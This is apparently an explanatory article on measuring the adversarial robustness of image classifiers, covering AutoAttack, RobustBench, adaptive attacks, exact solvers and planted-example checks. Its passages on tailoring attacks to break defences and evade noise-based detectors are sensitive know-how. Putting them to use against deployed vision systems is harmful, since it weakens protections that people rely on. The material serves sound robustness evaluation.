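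On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD reduced accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.16% with the targeted ratio loss. The plain margin loss also avoids most of the problem with cross-entropy, but it is less dependable than the ratio loss. Across the networks and attacks that Croce and Hein compared, it did up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points better.

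### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 classifiers without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. For the other, it gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used a far more compute-intensive attack with 180 restarts.

The median correction was 3.9 points. Thirteen corrections exceeded 10 points, and eight of those exceeded 30. Some papers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain some of the smallest corrections but not the large ones. Three of the largest were:

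| | MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang | k-winners network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 64.25% | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 30.50% | 69.62% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted ratio | 0.00% | 29.73% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.01% | 29.10% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 0.00% | 66.77% | 20.44% |
| All four | 0.00% | 26.93% | 18.50% |

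The corrections also changed the ranking of defences. Among 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the one with the highest reported robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and ranked 17th. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, reported at only 47.04%, fell to 44.04% and ranked tenth.

Classifiers with random components need a modified set of attacks. Croce and Hein averaged each APGD gradient over 20 computations and dropped FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the classifier label them correctly again. In all nine cases, the modified set gave a lower robust accuracy than the one reported, and in seven the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

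### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on the models submitted to their benchmark, RobustBench, as its standard evaluation. They accept only classifiers that generally have nonzero gradients, make no random choices and solve no optimisation problem while classifying an image. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the classifier more robust, and no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

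AutoAttack can overestimate the robust accuracy of a classifier that satisfies all three rules, as it did for the k-winners network. Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, which cut robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and RobustBench marks the model as needing further attacks.

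Other researchers can also submit results to RobustBench from better attacks or attacks designed for a particular defence. If one of these gives a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard shows the worst case over all evaluations in a separate column. A reader who wants the best available upper bound can use that column instead of the AutoAttack figure.

In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The leaders were:

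| Dataset and budget | Models | Highest AutoAttack accuracy | Its accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four leaders use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an already trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their mean. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so it does not cover later defences.

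### Attack sets for a chosen number of queries

AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time and has no setting that trades accuracy for speed. Scionis and colleagues instead built sets of minimum-norm attacks for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. One run of a set gives the whole robustness curve.

Their pool contained seven attack algorithms. Each could run without a target or towards each of nine wrong classes, and all but ALMA and DDN could also restart from five random points. Each run had at most 1,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues recorded how each run's distances shrank as it used more queries, on 17 of their 30 networks. They then chose the runs with a greedy procedure:

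1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way of giving one run more queries, up to 100, 200 and so on to 1,000.
3. For each option, compute how much it would raise the set's average optimality score, and divide by the number of queries it adds.
4. Choose the option with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the query budget is used up or no option helps.

The gain from adding an attack depends on the attacks already in the set. Suppose attacks P, Q and R score 90, 88 and 60 on their own with 400 queries each. The procedure chooses P first. If adding Q would raise the score to 91 and adding R would raise it to 95, the procedure chooses R next, although R is the weakest attack on its own.

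This also happened with real attacks. DDN tied for first place in AttackBench's l2 ranking on CIFAR-10, but none of the three l2 sets includes it. The sets use ALMA, PDGD and two versions of APGD that adjust the radius during the run. So a ranking of single attacks is a poor guide to choosing a set. The largest l-infinity set uses 8,000 more queries than the smallest, almost all of them for random restarts or for a new attack with its own restarts.

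Each larger set extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to reject a new defence early. If its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, more queries cannot raise the new defence's curve. But the older defence's curve is also only an upper bound, so a different attack could still reverse the order.

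Of the 30 networks, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and 10 were for ImageNet, and each was tested on 1,000 images. The comparison with AutoAttack below covers the 13 networks that were not used to choose the attacks. It gives the average difference in robust accuracy, in percentage points, at the standard perturbation budgets. A negative number means that the new set gave the lower and therefore better estimate.

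| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | +0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| l2 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| l-infinity | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Three ImageNet networks account for almost two thirds of the l2 improvement. On one of them, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the smallest set of attacks (4,000 queries per image) and 15.5% under a larger set (12,000). AutoAttack uses about 9,700 queries on each image it counts as robust, and the smallest set broke some of those images with fewer than half as many, so a larger query allowance does not explain the extra successes.

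The training norm seems to matter more. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against l-infinity perturbations. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only against l2 perturbations, the largest set and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.1 points in l2. This fits the earlier finding that attacks can do badly on a network trained in another norm. It also suggests that AutoAttack's l2 weakness has little effect on RobustBench, which tests models in the norm they were trained for.

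Scionis and colleagues also report that their largest sets had higher optimality scores than AutoAttack on most networks. That comparison favours the new sets, because the reference for the score comes from their own pool of attacks, which includes neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than any attack in the pool, its score does not increase for doing so. The figures at fixed budgets are better evidence because they do not depend on the pool.

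AutoAttack and the new sets succeed on different images, so a tester with enough computing time should run both and count an image as robust only if neither makes the network misclassify it. On 8 of the 13 networks, AutoAttack alone gave a lower l-infinity robust accuracy than 12,000 queries of the new set.

### Defences that need their own attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers reported an attempt to design attacks against their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques, though no single attack would have worked against every defence.

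Fitting an attack to a defence means finding out what makes standard attacks fail and changing the attack to get around it. The tester reads the code, forms a hypothesis about the weak point, tries the simplest attack that could exploit it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The changes usually concern one of three things:

- **The target of the attack.** The attack should include every step of the defence, especially any processing of the image before classification. If a defence has many parts, it may be enough to attack the one or two that matter.
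- **The loss.** A higher loss should always mean that the attack is closer to success. With some losses, even a perfect optimiser can reach the maximum without fooling the defence.
- **The search method.** If the gradient is misleading, averaging it over nearby points or using a gradient-free search may work better.

Changing how an attack searches can change the measured accuracy, as it did for the k-winners defence. Tiny changes to the image make this network's loss jump from one plateau to another, so the gradient at a single point doesn't predict the effect of a larger change. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners network from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. It computes two million gradients per image, far more than any standard set of attacks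 allows.

Attacking another of the thirteen defences required a new loss. This defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image as adversarial if the logits change too much. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, and Carlini-Wagner stops so close to the boundary that noise changes the prediction, so the detector can spot both. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used several kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

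Randomized classifiers can also make an attack look better than it is. One defence misclassified unmodified test images 5% to 10% of the time because its scores varied so much between runs. An attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. An attack with thousands of restarts would include such mistakes among its adversarial examples, so a tester should also measure how often the classifier errs on unmodified images.

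Standard evaluations have continued to overestimate robust accuracy since 2020. AutoAttack itself was too weak in the 2026 case where an ImageNet network's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two findings from 2025. Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean a picture before classification, loses its apparent robustness once the attack computes correct gradients and samples enough of the defense's randomness. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by separating the two logits in the margin, whose gradients can otherwise obscure each other.

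The TRADES result is the most worrying for testers, because a network trained with TRADES has no unusual component that would lead them to suspect a problem. Testers cannot conclude from a classifier's design alone that a standard set of attacks is enough, and they still need to check for failed attacks.

### The criticism that AutoAttack is easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so strongly that a simple detector can stop it. Their detector computes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image and passes the values to a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training and measured how many adversarial examples both fooled the network and escaped detection:

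| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled it and escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.7% |

The detector caught PGD as reliably as AutoAttack. Both attacks search a ball of fixed size, and neither minimizes the perturbation within it. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easy to detect at many of them, so perturbation size may not be the only reason it is detectable.

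Requiring an attack to avoid detection changes the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker must achieve. An adversarial example inside the norm ball counts against robust accuracy whether or not another program could detect it. To evaluate a classifier together with a detector, a tester must attack both at once, which AutoAttack was not designed to do. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a noise detector's detection rate from 71.4% to zero with an attack that took the detector into account.

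The criticism does apply to anyone who uses a leaderboard figure to predict how secure a classifier will be in deployment. Croce and colleagues caution that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in deployment. But the detector's results do not predict security in deployment either, because the attacks did not try to evade the detector and the success measure ignores false alarms. If half of the test images were clean, the published scores imply that the detector also rejected about 8% of the clean images.

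### What to run

Running APGD with cross-entropy and then with the targeted ratio loss on a few hundred images provides a quick check. This takes at most 2,000 queries per image, about a fifth of AutoAttack's maximum. In Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10, the second attack alone usually gave a robust accuracy close to that from all four AutoAttack attacks together. A low robust accuracy is enough to reject a defence, but a high one needs to be tested with more attacks.

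For a published claim about an ordinary deterministic network, evaluators should run all of AutoAttack on the full test set at the standard budget, so that readers can compare the result with RobustBench. They should add one of the query-budgeted sets if the claim covers a range of budgets, and especially if it concerns l2 robustness after l-infinity training. They should report the share of images classified correctly under every attack, the number of images, and the software version. If Square Attack lowers that share by more than 0.2 points, they should restart it many times and investigate why the gradient-based attacks failed.

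AutoAttack is only a first test for a defence that makes random choices, processes the image before classification, uses steps without useful gradients, solves an optimisation problem for each image, or can reject inputs. Evaluators should also build at least one attack that covers the complete defence, average over any randomness, and score the final adversarial examples on fresh runs of the classifier. They should publish the attacks that failed as well as the one that worked best, and release the code and the trained network so that other researchers can try to lower the reported robust accuracy.

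## Checking the best-of-all reference against exact answers

Comparing an attack with the best of all attacks doesn't account for smaller adversarial perturbations that the whole pool missed. On small networks, an exact solver can measure this remaining gap because it finds the minimal perturbation. In comparisons with exact solutions on such networks, good pools have come within a few percent of the minimal distance, though that difference can change robust accuracy by several percentage points. For larger networks, testers have to rely on planted adversarial examples and certificates.

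### How a solver finds the minimal perturbation

An exact solver takes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, together with a distance δ. It returns either an input within δ of the image that has a wrong label, or a proof that no such input exists. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the solver Reluplex in a binary search for the minimal perturbation:

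1. Run Carlini-Wagner and set an upper limit to the distance it finds. Set a lower limit of 0.
2. Run the solver with a distance halfway between the limits.
3. If it returns an adversarial example, lower the upper limit to that distance. If it returns a proof, raise the lower limit.
4. Stop when the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

In the one-dimensional example that defeated all three baselines, the margin stays at 1 up to a shift of 0.5 and reaches zero at 0.75. Suppose some attack has found an adversarial example at 0.9. The search then runs as follows:

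| Distance tested | Lowest margin within it | Result | Minimal perturbation lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | proof | 0.45 and 0.9 |
| 0.675 | 0.3 | proof | 0.675 and 0.9 |
| 0.7875 | −0.15 | adversarial example | 0.675 and 0.7875 |
| 0.73125 | 0.075 | proof | 0.731 and 0.788 |

Ten queries to the solver narrow the range to less than 0.001. The flat region around the input is not a problem because the solver does not use gradients.

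MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues, turns the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU whose input t lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The program describes its output z with a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

z ≥ t, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ t − l(1 − a).

The constraints force z = t when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. MIPVerify can check a single budget or minimise the distance directly.

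A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the ball needs no switch, so only the remaining units add to the on-off combinations that make the problem NP-hard. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU's input is s − 0.5, so it stays off at every shift up to 0.45. Tjeng and colleagues attribute much of their success on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs to stable units like this one.

A network's size is therefore only a rough guide to whether a solver can handle it. On an MNIST network trained to be certifiable, MIPVerify took an average of 3.5 seconds per image at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. When it had to compute the limits l and u over all possible images instead of just the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds and it ran out of time on 0.47% of the images. Reluplex finished only 38 of 90 searches on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

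For the certifiable network at that budget, MIPVerify found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest have none. The network's robust accuracy is therefore exactly 95.62%, the first such exact figure for an MNIST classifier. Tjeng and colleagues also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did across all the training methods and architectures they considered, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so that attack alone would have overestimated robust accuracy.

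### Carlini-Wagner against the minimum

Carlini and colleagues took ten MNIST images and attacked each towards all nine wrong classes, which gives 90 cases per network and norm. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training. On the cases that Reluplex finished, the results were:

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Mean distance, Carlini-Wagner | Mean minimal distance | Average reduction per case |
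|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Reluplex finished only six cases for the ordinary network in l1, too few to be useful.

Many individual errors were much larger than the averages. The minimal perturbation was often 30% or 40% shorter than the one Carlini-Wagner found, even on networks this small, because the attack had descended into a local minimum. Gradient descent reached the minimal adversarial example when the researchers first moved the image slightly towards it, but small moves in random directions did not help much.

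If Carlini-Wagner did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for other classes too. For a picture of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the minimal perturbations were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. Attacking all nine wrong classes is therefore less likely to find a near-minimal perturbation than nine independent attempts would be, and other attacks that follow gradients from the same image may well miss the shorter perturbations too.

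Unfinished searches make the averages less certain. For the ordinary network in l-infinity, Carlini-Wagner's mean distance was 0.042 on the finished cases and 0.063 on all 90, so the cases Reluplex finished were mostly those with short distances. Including the unfinished cases, at the best distance found before time ran out, lowers the average reduction to 6.0%, though longer searches could only have raised that number.

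An attack with a sizeable error can still give a correct comparison of two networks if its relative error is about the same on both. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

A solver can also improve on an attack without finding the exact minimum. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) started from the distance an attack had found and lowered it by 2% at a time, stopping when their solver proved that no closer adversarial example existed or when 30 minutes had passed. They used three fully connected MNIST networks and the l-infinity norm. They shortened Carlini-Wagner's perturbations in 85.2% of cases, by a median of 6% and at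 most 14%.

AutoAttack, itself a pool of four attacks, did worse in one respect. Wu and colleagues ran it inside a binary search over perturbation budgets, then used a solver to shorten its perturbations in 64 of 120 cases, by 26.3% on average and up to 58%. The binary search narrowed the budget to within 0.001, so any larger error means that AutoAttack failed at some budget where an adversarial example existed. These figures may understate AutoAttack's error, because the solver looked only for examples with the wrong label that AutoAttack had reached, and another class could have been closer.

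### A pool of seven attacks against the minimum

Marro and Lombardi made the largest comparison between attacks and exact distances, and released it as a dataset called UG100. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. On more than 2,200 images per dataset, they ran MIPVerify and seven attacks in the l-infinity norm: PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, the attack by Brendel and colleagues, the basic iterative method, the fast gradient sign method and uniform random noise. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

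They ran the attacks with long settings, meant to find the best adversarial examples, and again with much shorter ones. The next table shows by how much the mean distance from each attack exceeded the exact mean, averaged over the nine networks:

| Attack | MNIST, long | MNIST, short | CIFAR-10, long | CIFAR-10, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.98% | 16.23% | 19.36% | 20.18% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.52% | 22.55% | 10.67% | 17.44% |
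| DeepFool | 21.59% | 21.59% | 6.11% | 6.11% |
| Brendel and colleagues | 18.50% | 18.65% | 508.66% | 50.64% |
| All seven, best per image | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |

The best result from the pool of attacks for each image was more than twice as close to the exact distance as the result of any single attack. With the long settings, 98.4% of these best distances on CIFAR-10 and 79.8% on MNIST were within one pixel level of the exact distance.

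DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10, although in the 2019 comparison it had the largest mean gap of the three baselines on that dataset. The minimal perturbations on these small CIFAR-10 networks are probably short, and DeepFool's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. It is therefore unlikely to be the best single attack on large defended networks.

More computation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Brendel and colleagues was ten times further from the exact answers with the long settings (5,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.00001) than with the short ones (200 iterations at 0.001). If the learning rate limits the length of each step, the long run could move a total distance of only 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the short run. The attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original, so the long run probably ended before it got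 close to the original.

Marro and Lombardi also formed the best pool of each size. With the long settings, the overestimates were:

| Attacks in the pool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD: 10.98% | DeepFool: 6.11% |
| 2 | with Carlini-Wagner: 7.99% | with PGD: 4.71% |
| 3 | with Brendel and colleagues: 4.71% | with Carlini-Wagner: 2.54% |
| 4 | with DeepFool: 4.36% | with Brendel and colleagues: 2.21% |
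| 5 | with the basic iterative method: 4.09% | with the basic iterative method: 2.21% |
| 7 | 4.09% | 2.21% |

"Best" means that the pool's distances predicted the exact ones most closely, so another pool of the same size might have a smaller average error. On CIFAR-10, the three baselines together came within 2.54% of the exact distances, almost as close as all seven attacks. On MNIST, their error was at least 6.76%, which is the error of all the attacks, including the baselines, except the one by Brendel and colleagues. That attack was mediocre on its own, but it starts from a misclassified image, whereas the three baselines start at or near the original.

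Removing an attack from the pool shows how much it contributes. On MNIST with the long settings, dropping PGD only raised the pool's error from 4.09% to 4.26%, because the basic iterative method is nearly the same attack. On CIFAR-10, dropping DeepFool raised the error from 2.21% to 4.02%, and dropping Carlini-Wagner raised it to 3.83%. The fast gradient sign method and random noise added nothing measurable to either pool.

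The pool's error was also predictable. On average, a straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the overestimate. But a corrected distance is a prediction and no longer a proven upper bound. Nobody can check the line on a network too large for the solver, either.

The averages cover only the images that MIPVerify solved to optimality. It left unsolved 12% of the MNIST cases, 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and 44% of the cases on one CIFAR-10 network. The error ranged from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on an adversarially trained MNIST network.

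None of these experiments covers the worst failure in the 2019 comparison, which was an l2 attack on a network trained against l-infinity perturbations. The solvers computed l-infinity distances, except in the l1 cases by Carlini and colleagues. The error of 2% to 5% is therefore reasonable evidence of how accurate a varied pool of attacks is on a small, ordinary network, but not on a defence that masks its gradients.

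### From distance error to accuracy error

Suppose an attack's distances are all too long by a share r, so that it returns d(1 + r) for an image whose minimal perturbation is d. At a budget ε, the tester wrongly counts an image as robust if d is at most ε but d(1 + r) is greater than ε. These are the images with

ε/(1 + r) < d ≤ ε.

If R is the true robustness curve, the overestimate of robust accuracy is

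R(ε/(1 + r)) − R(ε).

The overestimate therefore depends on how steep the curve is just below the budget. For the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, the region attack's l2 curve fell from 73.6% at a budget of 1.0 to 25.8% at 1.5. If this is the true curve and it falls in a straight line between those budgets, it drops 95.6 points per unit of distance. With r = 5% and ε = 1.5, the interval runs from 1.429 to 1.5, so the overestimate is 0.071 × 95.6, or about 7 points. To keep the error below one point, the distances would have to be within about 0.7% of the minimum.

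The same distance error changes robust accuracy less on a flatter curve, and not at all where the curve is level. In the 2019 comparison, the Carlini-Wagner curve for the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 22.8% at a budget of 1.0 to 12.0% at 1.25. Distances 5% too long would raise the figure at 1.25 by about 2.6 points.

Some papers instead report the share q by which a solver shortened the attack's perturbation. A perturbation that a solver can shorten by 40% is 67% too long. With q, the interval runs from ε(1 − q) to ε, which is slightly wider for the same percentage. The 11.6% that Carlini and colleagues measured would amount to about 17 points on the steep MNIST curve.

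Real errors vary from image to image. If the distance is 50% too long for one image in ten and exact for the rest, the average error is again 5%. If the errors are unrelated to the distances, the tester miscounts a tenth of the images with distances between 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8 points on the steep curve. The average error therefore gives only a rough estimate of the accuracy error, and a tester who has the distance for each image should compute the accuracy error directly.

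### Known answers in larger networks

A tester can create a known answer in a network that is too large for a solver. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial example must exist, and then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
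2. Draw random points well inside the ball around the image, and others exactly at distance ε.
3. Train a new last layer to give the image and the inner points one label and the outer points another. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Scale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on the modified classifier.

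Every outer point is an adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy of the modified classifiers is 0%. An attack that succeeds on 80 of 100 images therefore overestimates robust accuracy by 20 percentage points. A tester can also run the whole pool of attacks on these classifiers, and any image that no attack succeeds on shows an error in the best-of-all reference.

The test also needs a control, because the planted examples could be so common that any attack would find them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore sample about as many random points from the ball as the attack makes queries, and record how often at least one is adversarial. If random sampling succeeds as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

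The one-dimensional example shows how the test exposes a faulty attack. Its only ReLU outputs max(0, s − 0.5), which is 0 for every shift up to 0.5 and reaches 0.5 at s = 1. Suppose the inner points lie within 0.4 of the input and the one outer point, the planted adversarial example, is at s = 1. A new last layer that switches labels at an output of 0.25 separates them and makes every shift above 0.75 adversarial. PGD started at the input fails because the gradient there is still zero. Sampling forty random points finds an adversarial shift 99.5% of the time, so PGD failed because of a fault in the attack, not because adversarial shifts were hard to find.

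Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, all in the l-infinity norm, and 11 evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For the other two, the researchers found serious problems in the evaluations and broke the defences with stronger attacks, which passed the test.

A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must not reject the outer points. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the modified task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore uses outer points that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

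An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defence may still be robust. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the planted examples may be easier to find than those of the original classifier. The modified classifier also has only two classes, so a tester has to replace APGD's logit-ratio losses with the plain margin, and the attack being tested then differs slightly from the original.

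Jung and Szyller instead planted mislabelled training examples, which they call canaries. They chose CIFAR-10 training images that a reference network easily confused with another class, gave each the label of its most likely wrong class, and trained the defended network on the altered set. They then kept the canaries that the network had learned to mislabel and ran 20 steps of PGD on each one towards its original label.

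When canaries made up 1% of the training set, an adversarially trained network learned the false label for 67.4% of them. PGD restored the original label for 91.1% of these learned canaries with perturbations of at most 8/255, and for 61.1% with at most 4/255. An ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on only 36.8% of the correctly classified test images. The canaries were chosen to lie near a decision boundary, so this difference does not measure an error in the ordinary attack.

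Unlike the modified classifiers of Zimmermann and colleagues, a canary does not guarantee that the ball contains a point with the label PGD is meant to restore. On a network trained with TRADES, PGD restored only 64.3% of the labels. For the other canaries, the ball may contain no such point, or PGD may have missed it. Canaries can therefore show where a defence is fragile, but an attack's failure on them does not prove that the attack is weak. Jung and Szyller also tried two certified defences and restored no label within a certified radius.

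### Brackets from certificates

Certificates limit how far the best-of-all reference can be from the true robust accuracy. If the pool of attacks gives a robust accuracy of U and a verifier certifies a share L of the images, no attack can lower the reference by more than U − L. An attack that gives an accuracy of A therefore overestimates robust accuracy by at least A − U and at most A − L.

AutoAttack left the certifiable CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues with 36.69% accuracy, and their verifier certified 35.84%. An attack that left 40% accuracy on the same images would therefore overestimate robust accuracy by at least 3.31 and at most 4.16 points. On their adversarially trained network, AutoAttack left 41.99% accuracy and the certified share was about zero, so an attack that left 45% could overestimate robust accuracy by anywhere from about 3 to about 45 points.

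Narrowing the gap between L and U takes the least compute if the attacks run first, then a fast incomplete verifier on the images where every attack failed, and an exact solver only on those still undecided. Tjeng and colleagues recommend exact solvers for this last group. Each image the solver decides either lowers U or raises L. In the MIPVerify run where the solver timed out on 0.47% of the images, the two bounds were 0.47 percentage points apart.

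An unfinished search for a minimal perturbation also gives lower and upper bounds on its size. After four queries in the one-dimensional example, the minimum was known to lie between 0.731 and 0.788. The attack's distance of 0.9 was therefore between 14% and 23% too long, and the exact excess is 20%.
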